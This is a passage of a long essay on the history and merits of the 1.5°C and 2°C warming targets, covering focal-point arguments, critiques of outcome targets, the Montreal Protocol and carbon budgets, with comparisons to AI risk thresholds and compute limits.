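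The 1.5°C goal and the liability sentence were both parts of a package that every government had to be able to accept. Burkett does not describe a direct trade of one for the other, and calling it that would oversimplify. The islands also did not necessarily give up their legal claims. Climate Home News' *Did the Paris deal rule out climate compensation?* points out that the sentence is in the non-binding decision, not the agreement itself, and Wilson Center's *Small Island States and the Paris Agreement* finds it unclear whether countries lost any rights they had under other international law.

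The bargain explains why the treaty contains two numbers. The October 2015 draft had offered three options in brackets: below 2°C, below 2°C or 1.5°C, and below 1.5°C. The final wording combines them, so people could disagree about what governments had promised. Fletcher and Hare consider 1.5°C legally binding and say that big emitters had tried to reduce it to an aspiration. Benjamin and Thomas sympathise with the islands but still describe it as aspirational. Climate Analytics' *Understanding the Paris Agreement's Long Term Temperature Goal* (2022) treats the two numbers as a single goal, with 1.5°C as the long-term limit. One reading of that limit allows warming to exceed 1.5°C temporarily, provided it always stays well below 2°C, while the other holds that warming should never exceed 1.5°C.

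### A report commissioned after the decision

After governments adopted the 1.5°C goal, the Paris conference invited the IPCC to report in 2018 on the effects of 1.5°C of warming and the emissions pathways that would limit warming to that level. At the time, scientists knew very little about the exact difference half a degree makes, according to The Conversation's *Climate change 1.5°C is worth striving for but is it feasible*. Researchers rushed to study this, and the IPCC could use only papers accepted by May 2018.

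The resulting special report found large differences for some kinds of harm:

| Harm | At 1.5°C | At 2°C |
|---|---|---|
| Further decline in coral reefs | 70–90% | more than 99% |
| Arctic summers free of sea ice | about one per century | at least one per decade |
| Insect species losing over half their range | 6% | 18% |
| Plant species losing over half their range | 8% | 16% |
| Vertebrate species losing over half their range | 4% | 8% |

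The species figures come from a sample of 105,000. The IPCC also estimated that sea level in 2100 would be about 0.1 metres lower at 1.5°C than at 2°C, so up to 10 million fewer people would face the associated risks, assuming the population of 2010 and no adaptation. By 2050, the lower limit could reduce the number of people exposed to climate risks and susceptible to poverty by up to several hundred million.

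These findings made it much harder to dismiss the half-degree difference as minor, but they didn't show that 1.5°C was special. Comparing 1°C with 1.5°C, or almost any other pair of temperatures, would also have favoured the lower one. The prospects for coral at 1.5°C had worsened since the dialogue, when experts had thought that up to half of the reefs might survive.

Negotiators chose the 1.5°C target for political reasons, the IPCC organised an assessment around it, and the results gave negotiators scientific grounds for insisting on it. *A history of the 1.5°C target* (Cointe and Guillemot, 2023) calls this relationship between climate science and politics "political calibration" and also describes it as a codependency. Politics had already led researchers to focus on the 550 ppm benchmark, but for 1.5°C governments openly requested the assessment.

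Some scientists doubted that a goal they thought unreachable deserved so much study. The scenarios available in 2015 reached 1.5°C only by exceeding it first and then removing large amounts of CO2 from the air. A scientist who considered this unrealistic could reasonably worry that an official report on such scenarios would make the goal look achievable. Oliver Geden, an IPCC lead author, said in Grist's *The world's most ambitious climate goal is essentially out of reach* that reaching 1.5°C did not violate the laws of physics, but "it just contradicts everything we know about how the world works".

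That is a good objection to presenting 1.5°C as a likely outcome, but a weaker one to comparing the harms, because people on a low-lying island have an interest in knowing what another half degree would do to them whether or not the world avoids it. Without the request from Paris, much of that comparison would probably have taken years longer.

The report's reception was also political. At climate talks in Poland two months after its publication, the United States and Saudi Arabia resisted endorsing it. A Saudi statement carried by BSS, Bangladesh's national news agency, complained of "limited literature". Governments had asked for the report because the literature was limited.

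### From second number to first

After 2018, 1.5°C gradually replaced 2°C as the figure people used to judge climate policy. The IPCC had found that keeping to it would require net-zero CO2 emissions by around 2050, and governments and companies began to set net-zero dates to match. Companies including Apple and Google claimed to be aligning their operations with 1.5°C. Saudi Arabia had fought hardest against the review, but its national oil company, Saudi Aramco, made the same claim, as *1.5 Degrees Was Never the End of the World* notes.

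The British hosts of the 2021 climate conference in Glasgow adopted the slogan "keep 1.5 alive", which closely resembled the islands' slogan from 2009. In the Glasgow Climate Pact, governments repeated the Paris wording with both numbers. They also recognised that the impacts of climate change would be much lower at 1.5°C than at 2°C, and resolved to pursue efforts to stay within the lower limit. They listed the emission cuts needed for 1.5°C, including a 45% reduction in CO2 by 2030 from the 2010 level, but not those needed for 2°C.

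Governments made this change without amending the treaty. According to The Economist's *The world is going to miss the totemic 1.5°C climate target*, people had come to treat a "stretch goal" as a "paramount one", and in 2025 the International Court of Justice also treated 1.5°C as the primary goal. The world had already warmed by more than 1.1°C by the time of the Glasgow conference, so when the islands won the argument for 1.5°C, less than 0.4°C of further warming remained before the limit.

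## The case for an agreed number that was not derived from science

Governments never derived 2°C or 1.5°C from a level of acceptable risk, but Jaeger and Jaeger argue that the world needed a common number more than it needed the correct one. They doubt that any method could have produced a number everyone would accept, and they think a number can help people act together even if its exact value is partly arbitrary.

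### Why the usual methods do not settle the number

If everyone knew that gradual change suddenly gave way to catastrophe at 2°C, that cliff would justify the limit and nobody would need a convention. But the possible cliffs are at different temperatures. The simulations of the Atlantic circulation that the Jaegers discuss suggest a limit of about 2.5°C. Sea-level rise points to a much tighter limit. In the past, sea level moved by about 20 metres for each degree of temperature change, and 2°C of warming could raise it by more than 30 metres over the next few millennia. James Hansen and colleagues therefore argued in 2008 for cutting CO2 from 385 ppm to at most 350 ppm. Another study found that the greenhouse gases already in the air implied a rise of about 25 metres. The Jaegers point out that this reasoning, taken at face value, leads back to the pre-industrial level of 280 ppm.

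Cost-benefit analysis doesn't settle the number either, since published figures can support anything from less than 1°C to about 3.5°C. Koomey, in *The Case for the 2 C Warming Limit*, adds that economists who calculate an optimum still make value judgements. They bury these judgements in technical choices, such as how heavily to discount future costs. Governments that choose a limit make the main value judgement openly, at the start. Analysts can then work backwards from the limit to a carbon budget, the speed of the necessary cuts, and the amount of fossil fuel that has to stay in the ground. Koomey and two co-authors had already done this in a 1989 book, which had a chapter on how much fossil fuel the world could still burn. The method works with any reasonable limit, and Koomey calls 2°C "a value choice that is informed by science".

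### What a common number adds

When the Jaegers' dozen strangers try to meet in Paris, nobody gains by going anywhere except where the others go. Emission cuts look different, because a country that does nothing still benefits from everyone else's cuts. The Jaegers reply that an economy can settle into more than one stable pattern. For example, clean technology tends to get cheaper as more countries buy it, and a carmaker has more reason to drop petrol engines if all its main markets are planning to. A simple formula illustrates the idea:

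net gain from switching = a × s − c,

where s is the share of the world economy that a country expects to switch to clean energy, c is the cost of switching alone, and a is the extra gain from switching if everyone else does too. If a is 10 and c is 4, switching pays for any country that expects more than 40% of the world to join it. It is then stable for nobody to switch and also stable for everybody to switch, and expectations decide between the two. A number that all governments have publicly accepted could push expectations past 40%.

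But if c is larger than a, a country loses by switching even when all the others switch, and agreeing on a number doesn't change that. The Jaegers partly concede this. They call it naive to imagine that countries would risk disrupting their economies just because they expect others to do the same. Some countries have to go first and show that switching is affordable, which the Jaegers thought it was. They estimated that supplying half the world's energy from fossil fuels with carbon capture would take about €3 trillion of investment, or €0.3 trillion a year for ten years, when the world was investing about €12 trillion a year.

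Agreeing to a distant goal requires very little of a government, so it is also unclear how much the agreement reveals. In *When Do Aspirational Goals Matter*, Benveniste, Moravcsik and Oppenheimer (2025) searched 696 environmental agreements for ambitious, non-binding goals and looked closely at eight problems. They found a possible effect on policy in only two, acid rain and the ozone layer. In both cases, domestic pressure and encouragement for governments that were already keen explained the effect better than focal points between governments did. This is weak evidence against the Jaegers, because only the climate goal, out of the eight, included a number.

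Climate scientists who defend 2°C usually stress how easy it is to understand. In 2014 David Victor and Charles Kennel proposed replacing it with a set of planetary "vital signs", and *Scientists weigh in on 2C target for curbing global warming* (Pidcock 2014) collected replies. Reto Knutti, who later helped write the critique that found no scientific assessment behind 2°C, still defended it as "an anchor, a focal point that people can easily understand and refer to". He thought that arguing over many indicators would further delay the negotiations. Thomas Stocker, then an IPCC co-chair, agreed that the target was oversimplified but valued it for being "pragmatic, simple and straightforward to understand". Gabi Hegerl noted that many other changes, such as Arctic warming, follow the global temperature closely anyway.

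Some people who want to abandon temperature limits still want a single figure. In *As we breach 1.5°C*, Quagraine, Lynas and Ellis (2026) propose tracking the growth rate of clean energy minus the growth rate of total energy demand. They write that the world needs "one clear number" (quoted in Earth Notes' *General Bibliography*).

### The speed-limit comparison

The Jaegers compare 2°C to the 50 km/h speed limit in many European cities. The limit is 50 rather than 47 or 53 because 50 is a focal point. It is the same for skilled and unskilled drivers, and for fast and slow cars, because a uniform limit leads to fewer accidents. A limit of 10 km/h would make driving pointless, and 100 km/h would make it too dangerous. A city can pick a number inside the acceptable range without working out exactly where that range begins and ends, and adjust it if experience gives a reason to. Scientists can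 supply accident statistics and sit on committees, but nobody expects them to discover the correct speed.

Others have used speed limits to explain that risk rises gradually. In Carbon Trust's *The 1.5C challenge*, a 2023 interview, the climate scientist Richard Betts says that a 70 mph motorway limit doesn't make 69 safe and 71 dangerous. He sees both that limit and 1.5°C as judgements about what is acceptable. The Conversation's *Why is climate change’s 2 degrees Celsius of warming limit so important* compares 2°C to a 30 mph limit for trucks coming down a mountain. A driver who can't keep to 30 should try for 35 or 40, because 70 probably means a crash at the bottom.

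The Jaegers similarly think that a likely overshoot is no argument against a 2°C limit, just as speeding is no argument against speed limits. They wanted warming to settle at no more than 2°C from about 2100, even if it went higher first.

The comparison with a speed limit fits how the number was chosen much better than how it is supposed to work. A driver has a speedometer and a brake, and may be fined for speeding. A government has no instrument that shows its share of 2°C, and nobody fines it for exceeding that share. The Jaegers admit that the target does not describe individual actions as a speed limit does, but they say it implies a "collective narrative" of far more effective action, which is much weaker than a rule. A closer comparison would be a city that announces a limit on the average speed of all its traffic, asks drivers to choose their own speeds, and employs no police. Some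 drivers might slow down, but they wouldn't know from the announcement by how much.

Mistakes are also much harder to correct with a temperature limit than with a speed limit. A city can try 50 km/h and change to 30 later, and a speeding driver can brake within seconds. Betts expected a return from overshoot to take decades or centuries, and pointed out that nobody had yet proven the technology for removing CO2 at scale. The Jaegers' relaxed attitude to overshoot is therefore harder to defend than their case for having a number.

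### Precaution

The Jaegers explain why a common number might help, but that is not a reason to choose 2°C rather than 4°C. Otto and Held (2022), in *Targets in International Climate Policy*, fill much of that gap with the precautionary principle, which holds that uncertainty about a serious threat does not justify inaction. They describe climate change as a chain of causes. Emissions raise the amount of CO2 in the air, which traps more heat, which raises the temperature, which damages crops and much else, which costs money. A cost-benefit analyst has to follow the chain to the end. Someone applying the precautionary principle stops where knowledge becomes too poor to continue, and sets the limit there. In 1995 the German advisory council stopped at temperature, treating warming beyond the range of past climates as imprudent without first putting a price on the damage.

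This reasoning leads to a rough range rather than an exact figure. In 1987 Germany's physical and meteorological societies argued that the global temperature had varied by no more than 1.5–2°C since the last ice age, and called for a limit of 1.5°C. The German council reasoned similarly but added its half-degree margin and arrived at 2°C.

Hans Joachim Schellnhuber, whose reasoning lay behind the council's limit, told Otto and Held in 2018 that precaution had mattered at the beginning. By then he thought the principle was meant for unlikely harms, and drastic climate damage had become probable. He preferred to justify the limit by the need to avoid tipping points. This strengthens the case for acting, but it doesn't single out 2°C, because tipping points occur at different temperatures.

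Oliver Geden, a critic of the target, granted in the same interviews that 2°C had served as a focal point and structured the debate. He did not think it had guided action enough, and he doubted that people knew what it implied. If only people who understood the implications had supported it, he said, "we might only have 5,000 supporters". Niklas Höhne, who has advised negotiators, preferred a target of zero emissions because everyone can see what it requires of them. Schellnhuber conceded that this might work better in practice, but warned that the date for reaching zero could be arbitrary unless it came from a temperature limit. The 2050 date for net zero came from the 1.5°C limit, and The Economist credits it with galvanising politicians and businesses.

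### What the move to 1.5°C does to the argument

The Jaegers wrote that "2 is a much better focal point than, say, 1.5". Schellnhuber also liked 2, because it was the simplest possible number and because a body temperature 2°C above normal means a serious infection. But the Jaegers were wrong about which number would prevail. The treaty included 1.5°C five years after their paper, and 1.5°C had become the main goal within about another six years.

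The Jaegers were not necessarily wrong about focal points. People trying to meet in Paris go to the Eiffel Tower because they expect others to think of it, and a slogan, a treaty and an IPCC report can create the same expectation about 1.5°C. Simplicity still mattered, since the serious contenders were whole or half degrees. The Jaegers also allowed for changing the number, but only after several decades of serious effort had given people experience to learn from. The island states got it changed much sooner by arguing about who would be harmed.

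Focal points can be renegotiated, but this weakens the theory. If a determined campaign can make almost any simple number salient, salience doesn't help much in predicting which number will be adopted. A government that expects the number to change again also has less reason to plan around it.

Once the 1.5°C target was established, people were strongly committed to it. Hadden and Prakash (2024), in *The value of unrealistic targets*, observe that major campaign groups kept supporting it as evidence grew that it was unrealistic. People who publicly doubted it met "pretty aggressive pushback", according to Scientific American. One would expect people to treat a focal point this way, but it makes bad news harder to discuss.

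Having two numbers at once should make coordination harder. If Paris had two equally famous towers and each of the twelve strangers picked one at random, the chance of all of them meeting would be

2 × (1/2)¹² = 1/2,048.

Temperature limits are more forgiving, because a country that aims for 1.5°C is also helping to keep warming below 2°C. But the lower limit requires much faster emissions cuts, and AirClim's *Global climate targets* reports that some decision-makers read the Paris wording as a choice between the two. A government planning for 1.8°C could then say it was honouring the agreement, and an island state could dispute that.

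### An agreed number for AI

The same argument can be made for catastrophic AI risk. Even if nobody can derive a limit on the yearly probability of catastrophe that rival governments would all accept, those governments could still agree on one in a million, for example, because it is a round number and they need a common limit.

Nardo (2023), in *The 0.2 OOMs/year target*, makes a similar case, though for a limit on computation rather than a probability. An OOM is an order of magnitude, or a factor of ten. The number of calculations used in the largest AI training runs was growing by about 0.5 OOMs a year, which means it roughly tripled. Nardo proposed a maximum of 0.2 OOMs, or 58% a year, starting from 10²⁴ calculations in 2022. The ceiling for any year Y is then

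log₁₀(ceiling) = 24 + 0.2 × (Y − 2022).

Nardo took the 2°C target as a model and deliberately gave no justification for the figure, so that people could unite behind it for different reasons. Nardo also set the starting date in the past so that no one could get a looser ceiling by delaying the talks.

In one respect, this ceiling is more like a speed limit than 2°C is, because it applies to each model separately and a developer can check its own training run. But GPT-4, which OpenAI had released two weeks earlier, was about 18 times over the ceiling for 2023 on Nardo's figures and would not have been allowed until 2029. Competitors without such a model would have had to stay behind OpenAI for six years.

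Others have asked for agreement on risk itself. Before the February 2025 summit, the Centre for Future Generations think tank's *Policy recommendations for the AI Action Summit Paris* called for consensus on "acceptable risk levels" as the foundation of safety standards, citing aviation and nuclear power. This is not quite the same as the Jaegers' argument, because aviation regulators had accident rates to start from.

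*Notes from the other existential risk*, a 2026 essay by a climate practitioner, credits the climate targets with having "focused minds" and given advocates something to hold governments to. But the author thinks that many people came to see 1.5°C as a cliff edge, which left the movement on the defensive when 2024 exceeded it. For AI, the essay recommends preparations that hold up under several risk scenarios, rather than more argument about where the threshold lies. It also notes that AI has only a handful of leading developers and a dozen or two states that matter, compared with billions of emitters. A group that small can negotiate over details, so it may have less need for a number that is useful mainly because everyone knows it.

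## The case against steering by a single outcome number

Most critics of temperature limits agree that climate policy needs goals. They object to goals that describe the state of the whole planet, because no government can act on the planet's temperature directly.

### Victor and Kennel's "vital signs"

In October 2014, a year before the Paris conference, the political scientist David Victor and the physicist Charles Kennel called on governments to drop the 2°C goal. They thought the world was very likely to miss it, according to UC San Diego's *Ditch the 2° C Warming Goal*. They argued that because the goal sounded firm but concerned the future, politicians could "pretend that they are organizing for action" while most did little, and could ignore the need to prepare for a warmer climate. Kennel added that diplomats who negotiate a temperature goal "do not know what they are signing up to".

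Victor and Kennel also considered surface temperature a poor measure of the problem. It had hardly risen since 1998, although the oceans were absorbing 93% of the excess heat and the Arctic was warming quickly. They wanted to track a set of "vital signs" for the planet, including ocean heat, Arctic temperatures and greenhouse gas concentrations, much as doctors track blood pressure, heart rate and body mass index.

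Stefan Rahmstorf, a climate scientist at the Potsdam Institute, replied the same day. Stefan Rahmstorf, in *Limiting global warming to 2 °C* (2014), pointed out that single years typically stray from the long-term trend by only about 0.1°C, so a short pause has little bearing on a 2°C limit. The pause didn't last anyway, and 2024 became the first year above 1.5°C. Rahmstorf thought that governments needed one indicator to cover many risks, and that a limit on greenhouse gas concentrations would be further removed from the harm. If climate sensitivity is between 1.5°C and 4.5°C, holding CO2 at 450 ppm eventually leads to warming of

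ΔT = S × log₂(450 / 280) ≈ 1.0°C to 3.1°C.

Governments that had agreed on a 450 ppm limit might have to renegotiate it as estimates of climate sensitivity improved. With a 2°C limit, they could keep the number and adjust only their emissions plans.

But the uncertainty doesn't go away. The concentration that eventually leads to 2°C is

C = 280 × 2^(2/S) ≈ 381 to 706 ppm,

and the atmosphere had passed the lower figure by 2008. A finance minister whose government has accepted 2°C can't tell from that how much coal the country may burn. In a long response published by The New York Times (2014), Victor quoted a summary of the choice by Michael Oppenheimer, who defended the 2°C limit. Temperature is related only probabilistically to emissions, and CO2 concentration only probabilistically to harm. Victor preferred to be closer to emissions, because in his view goals change behaviour only if the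 indicators respond to people's actions within a few years. He knew of no complex area of regulation that relied on a single indicator, and gave central banking and trade policy as examples.

The two sides also disagreed about whether 2°C was feasible. In *UN climate change talks*, Hare, Schleußner and Schaeffer cited the IPCC's finding that it was technically and economically feasible at low to modest cost. They accused Victor and Kennel of presenting a guess about politicians as a scientific fact. Rahmstorf cited the IPCC's central estimate that meeting the target would reduce annual growth by 0.06 percentage points, for example from 2% to 1.94%. By 2100 people would be consuming about 5% less than they otherwise would, and would reach the same level of consumption two and a half years later.

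Victor had helped write the IPCC summary that contained this figure, and objected to how Rahmstorf used it. The figure came from only 14 model runs, which assumed that all countries would cooperate almost immediately and that every technology would be available. More realistic assumptions could triple the cost or worse, and under them many models could not produce a scenario that kept warming below 2°C. Nearly all the successful runs relied heavily on growing plants, burning them for energy and burying the CO2, and Victor wrote that no facility of this kind existed anywhere.

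Much of this dispute is about the word "feasible". Rahmstorf allowed that pessimism about politics might be justified, and Victor accepted that 2°C might be achievable with heroic efforts. Victor was more realistic about what governments were likely to do. However, people can have good reasons to aim for a target they will probably miss. Hare and colleagues feared that dropping the limit would encourage countries to build more coal plants.

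Replacing the temperature limit with vital signs wouldn't necessarily make the task easier. Hare and colleagues noted that limits on sea-level rise or ocean acidification would require deeper emissions cuts than 2°C alone. The German advisory council had already proposed limiting sea-level rise to one metre and the fall in ocean pH to 0.2, but in addition to the 2°C limit.

### A target that nobody in particular can miss

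*This is the only climate target that really matters* (Geden, 2016) argues that a temperature target applies to the whole Earth system and therefore to no particular government. This objection would apply even if 2°C were easy to achieve. Scientists have no formula for dividing the effort fairly, so each government can choose a method that suits it and declare its policies compatible with the target. If twenty governments each claim 8% of the remaining carbon budget, each claim may look reasonable, but together they have claimed 160%. Only the global total can reveal the excess, and it doesn't show which governments are responsible.

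Geden attributes this to political incentives. Politicians have to satisfy different groups, and they can do so by being ambitious in speeches and agreements but cautious in action. A distant collective target makes this easy. In his view, ambitious UN targets have served as "a substitute for action". His main example is the Paris Agreement, where governments promised to keep warming well below 2°C while their pledges implied 3°C to 3.5°C by 2100.

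He also blames the experts who advise them. In 2007 the IPCC stated that emissions had to peak by 2015 to keep warming within 2°C. In its next report, seven years later, it included paths that stayed within the limit even though emissions in 2030 were higher than in 2014. *Climate advisers must maintain integrity* (Geden, 2015) explains how this was possible. Advisers had once considered it infeasible to cut emissions by more than 3% a year, but the new paths required 6%. If emissions fall by a constant fraction r every year from a starting level E, the total still to come is roughly

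E ÷ r.

If emissions fall by 3% a year, the total from then on equals about 33 years of emissions at the starting level. At 6% a year, it equals about 17 years. An adviser who raises the rate assumed to be achievable from 3% to 6% therefore allows the world to wait another 16 or 17 years before it starts cutting, for the same total.

Advisers increased the amount of CO2 that the world could still emit, sometimes doubling it, by assuming that people would remove CO2 from the air later in the century. In most of the models, this required about 500 million hectares of land for energy crops, 1.5 times the area of India. Advisers could then tell politicians every few years that time was running out but that 2°C was still achievable. According to University of Hamburg (2018), Geden suggested that scientists call 1.5°C implausible unless governments do certain things, rather than feasible if they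 do.

Rahmstorf replied that Geden's claim "simply disagrees with what most scientific assessments have shown" (quoted in the comments on *Geden in nature*, von Storch, 2015). That isn't a strong answer, since Geden is criticizing the assumptions behind those assessments.

There is a better reply to Geden's alternative, a target of zero emissions. Under such a target every country's emissions must peak, fall and reach zero, and anyone can see whether they are going up or down. But Kelly Levin of the World Resources Institute, an environmental research group, told Scientific American's *Should the World Ditch the 2-Degree Celsius Target?* that the world could reach net zero and still exceed the temperature goal. Suppose it emits 40 billion tonnes of CO2 in 2020 and none in 2050. If emissions fall in a straight line, the total is

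40 × 30 ÷ 2 = 600 billion tonnes.

If they stay level until 2045 and then fall steadily to zero, the total is

40 × 25 + 40 × 5 ÷ 2 = 1,100 billion tonnes.

Both worlds meet the 2050 target, but the second emits nearly twice as much. To say which path is good enough, someone still has to decide how much warming is acceptable. Levin's point is a reason to keep a temperature limit as a background reference, but it doesn't answer Geden's complaint that such a limit cannot be used to hold any one government to account.

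### The imaginary cliff

A temperature limit can also give the impression that disaster begins when the world crosses it. *Why setting a climate deadline is dangerous* (Asayama, Bellamy, Geden, Hulme et al., 2019) describes how this happened with 1.5°C. Warming rises almost in proportion to the total CO2 emitted, so scientists could convert the limit into a carbon budget. Dividing the budget by current annual emissions gives the number of years left. Research institutes in Germany and Canada put countdown clocks on their websites.

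In late 2018 newspapers and activists began to claim that the world had twelve years to prevent a climate catastrophe. Asayama and colleagues trace the figure to the IPCC's special report. On its estimates of the warming so far and the rate per decade, the time left before 1.5°C was

(1.5 − 1.0) ÷ 0.2 = 2.5 decades.

That leads to a date around 2040. The IPCC gave a likely range of 2030 to 2052, and the twelve years ran from 2018 to the start of that range. The slogan therefore turned the early end of an estimate into a deadline. It also implied a sudden change at 1.5°C, but Hulme told Grist in 2025 that no scientific analysis of these thresholds had found a "cliff edge".

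Asayama and colleagues expected several kinds of harm from this way of thinking. Policymakers under pressure to meet a deadline may look for ways to extend it. They could redefine success to allow an overshoot, or use solar geoengineering (reflecting sunlight away from the Earth), which could keep the temperature below the limit without any cut in emissions. Talk of an emergency could also help justify authoritarian government. If the deadline passes without an obvious catastrophe, people may stop trusting climate scientists. Hulme also worried that people who took 1.5°C for a point of no return would give up after the world passed it, though that prediction needs to be checked against evidence.

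Wagner and Samaras, in *Do We Really Have Only 12 Years to Avoid Climate Disaster?*, defend the deadline while admitting it is technically wrong. They quote the climate scientist Kate Marvel, who compares climate change to "a slope we slide down". But they trace the twelve years to an IPCC finding that a 1.5°C path requires cutting global emissions by about half by 2030. They think ten or twelve years is close enough to focus people's attention and long enough to replace a good deal of equipment. A car sold in 2020 might still be on the road in 2040, so policies to replace it have to start early.

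That reading of the slogan is much easier to defend. A carmaker can plan around a date for halving emissions, but not around a forecast of when the temperature will pass a threshold. The UN's development goals, which Hulme offers as an example of a better approach, also have a 2030 deadline, but nobody thinks reducing poverty will become pointless after that. The damage seems to come more from believing that it will be too late to act after a deadline than from setting one.

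In *Threshold, budget and deadline* (2021), Shinichiro Asayama grants that scarcity of time makes people concentrate, a benefit researchers call a "focus dividend". But it also makes them neglect whatever seems less urgent, such as whether a poor country should be allowed to extract its own fossil fuels for development. Yet he also praises the Green New Deal, an American proposal that combined climate policy with jobs, housing and healthcare, and which he says the twelve-year slogan helped inspire. In that case, the deadline seems to have widened the debate.

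### Whether the number displaces better goals

Pielke, the political scientist who repeated the German council's calculation, calls 2°C "completely arbitrary" and expects that governments will have to revisit the aims of climate policy if warming passes the limits. In AEI's *When Less Warming Means More Fear* (2025), he says campaigners once justified rapid change by pointing to projected warming of 4°C, 5°C or even 6°C by 2100. He accuses them of lowering the temperature that they describe as apocalyptic when those projections fell.

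Calling the 2°C target "completely arbitrary" goes too far, because the evidence ruled out most other numbers, though it didn't single out 2°C. Scientific judgements about danger also changed. Asayama notes that in 2001 the IPCC rated the risk of events such as the collapse of the great ice sheets as "high" from about 5.5°C of warming. By 2018 it had lowered that threshold to less than 2°C. Some campaigners may have exaggerated, but people who now worry about lower temperatures than they did in 2001 have a scientific reason to.

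Some critics think an arbitrary temperature target does harm by taking attention away from more useful goals. *Going beyond two degrees?* (Jordan, Rayner and colleagues, 2013) describes sceptics, including Victor, who argue that UN climate policy may have impeded more effective efforts, such as local investment in low-carbon technology. An article in ScienceAlert criticises the Paris Agreement for expressing the problem as a temperature, which focuses on symptoms rather than causes.

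Defenders reply that governments can have both kinds of goal. Victor and Kennel had cited the UN's Millennium Development Goals of 2000 as a model because the UN turned eight broad aims into 21 targets and 60 indicators. A response in Grist welcomed a climate version but asked why it should replace 2°C, which is meant to show whether everyone's combined efforts are enough. Oppenheimer similarly told National Geographic that scientists could refine the target, for example with better predictions of regional risks, without discarding it.

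Geden's own work contains some evidence for this reply. *Modifying the 2°C Target* (Geden 2013) reports that the European Union derived its goal of cutting emissions by 80–95% by 2050 directly from the 2°C limit. In that case, a temperature limit led to a goal for action instead of displacing one. But the EU was unusually committed to climate policy, so this is weak evidence about less willing governments.

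Jordan and colleagues considered what might replace the 2°C target. Governments could aim for 2°C while preparing for 4°C, adopt other measures of danger, or settle for whatever was politically achievable. The researchers thought some of these options were so risky and uncertain that decision-makers might return to 2°C as the "least unattractive course of action".

### Regulating causes: the Montreal Protocol

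Although their objections differ, these critics mostly want goals tied more closely to what people do. Geden would regulate emissions until they reach zero. Hulme would speed up the move away from fossil fuels without fixed deadlines. Geden cites the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer, as a precedent. He points out that it mainly aims to phase out harmful substances and has no stabilisation target for the layer itself.

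The original treaty covered five chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators and spray cans, and three halons, used in fire extinguishers. Industrialised countries had to bring their consumption of the CFCs back to its 1986 level, then cut it to 80% of that level, and then to 50% by the end of the 1990s. In 1990 and 1992 governments tightened the schedule, so that industrialised countries had to end almost all consumption of CFCs by 1996. Developing countries got more time. The treaty defines consumption as

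production + imports − exports,

with each chemical weighted by how much ozone it destroys.

A government can calculate this figure from the records of its own factories and customs offices, and a government that exceeds its limit can't blame the rest of the world. If the treaty had instead set a maximum global ozone loss of 5%, every government could have endorsed it, disputed its own share and waited decades to see whether the world stayed within the limit. Under the actual treaty, governments could tighten the schedule several times without ever agreeing on how much ozone loss was tolerable.

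However, CFCs were a much easier target than CO2. Fairly few companies made them, and substitutes were available or on the way, while CO2 comes from most of the world's energy supply. The Kyoto Protocol also set dated limits on national emissions, and Victor had argued early on that negotiating binding targets this way would never work. Making a duty precise enough to enforce also gives countries something specific to refuse. In 2009 large emerging economies accepted 2°C partly because it left each country's share open, so the vagueness that Geden criticises may have been necessary to get their agreement.

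Regulating causes still requires checking outcomes. Scientists have to measure the ozone layer to find out whether the schedules are strict enough. Levin makes much the same point about net zero.

### Capability thresholds and the discussion in Paris

For AI, the nearest equivalent is a capability threshold, an ability that triggers set safeguards once a model has it. For example, a developer might promise not to release a model that can help a novice make a biological weapon until safeguards reliably block such requests. The developer can test for that ability without estimating the probability of an attack. The campaign for red lines, which would prohibit some AI uses or behaviours outright, also avoids probabilities.

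At the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025, experts discussed whether AI should have probabilistic limits like those in aviation and nuclear power. The UK government's AI Security Institute and the AI unit of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, hosted the discussion. Participants included representatives of the nuclear and aviation industries, the EU AI Office, the AI developers Google DeepMind and Meta, the Frontier Model Forum (an industry body), and the non-profits Humane Intelligence and SaferAI.

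The OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* puts its main warning under the heading "Beware the analogy". Frontier AI models are new and keep changing, so there is little data on past incidents. They are also general-purpose, which makes it hard to estimate all their risks. Someone objected that the nuclear industry was still new when people began to discuss thresholds for it. That is a fair answer to the lack of data, but not to the difficulty of estimating a general-purpose model's risks. A reactor has one main job, and engineers can list many of the ways it might fail, whereas a general-purpose model can cause harm through whatever its users ask it to do.

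The participants thought thresholds were useful when someone could check them. Capability thresholds are fairly easy to check, because developers and governments can each run their own tests on the models. Developers often set these thresholds for three areas: cybersecurity, autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. But some participants warned against applying one standard to all three, since cybercrime is an established problem and the risks from autonomous AI are newer. They also warned that experts could miss other dangers if they all concentrate on the same few areas.

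Several participants said that it is hard to translate between capability and risk. Developers have no agreed method for this, so they set thresholds in different ways. A developer can therefore know exactly which safeguards a threshold requires without knowing how much danger remains once they are in place. Governments have the opposite problem with the 2°C target, because they know the result they want but not what each of them must do. Developers who use capability thresholds also still have to decide how safe is safe enough. The participants considered every threshold a value judgement, and noted that a precise probability can make this harder to see.

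Capability thresholds also differ from the ozone schedules in that AI developers have written them into their own safety frameworks, while governments negotiated the limits on CFCs together. The Paris discussion left open what should happen when a model crosses a threshold and how to stop developers from gaming the tests.

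## The case for stating an accepted probability of catastrophe

Some critics agree that the world needs a temperature limit, but object that governments never stated what chance of exceeding it they would accept. Scientists supplied those odds when they calculated how much CO2 the world could still emit. On this view, the odds matter about as much as the choice between 1.5°C and 2°C, but far fewer people have debated them.

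### From degrees to tonnes

The warming from CO2 depends on the total that people have ever emitted, and hardly at all on when they emitted it. In 2021 the IPCC reaffirmed that the relation is close to a straight line. Its best estimate was that every 1,000 billion tonnes of CO2 adds 0.45°C, with a likely range of 0.27°C to 0.63°C. People emitted about 2,390 billion tonnes between 1850 and 2019, so the best estimate of the resulting warming is

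2,390 × 0.45 ÷ 1,000 ≈ 1.1°C,

which is close to what scientists had measured by then.

CO2 emissions therefore have to reach net zero before warming can stabilise at any level, and every temperature limit corresponds to a total amount of CO2. The carbon budget is the part of that total the world hasn't yet emitted.

A group of climate scientists recalculates the budget every year using the IPCC's method. Its latest estimate for 1.5°C starts from the average human-caused warming of 2016 to 2025, which was 1.24°C, and sets aside 0.10°C for future warming from causes other than CO2. The rest is available for CO2:

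(1.5 − 1.24 − 0.10) ÷ 0.45 × 1,000 ≈ 360 billion tonnes.

This amount is counted from the middle of the decade. By the end of 2025 the world had emitted 213 billion tonnes of it, and feedbacks such as thawing permafrost account for about 7 billion more, which leaves roughly 140 billion tonnes. The published figure is 130 billion, and the difference is probably due to rounding.

A budget based on the best estimate has about an even chance of keeping warming below the limit, because the true effect of each tonne is about as likely to be larger as smaller. A more cautious planner could assume 0.63°C per 1,000 billion tonnes, the top of the likely range:

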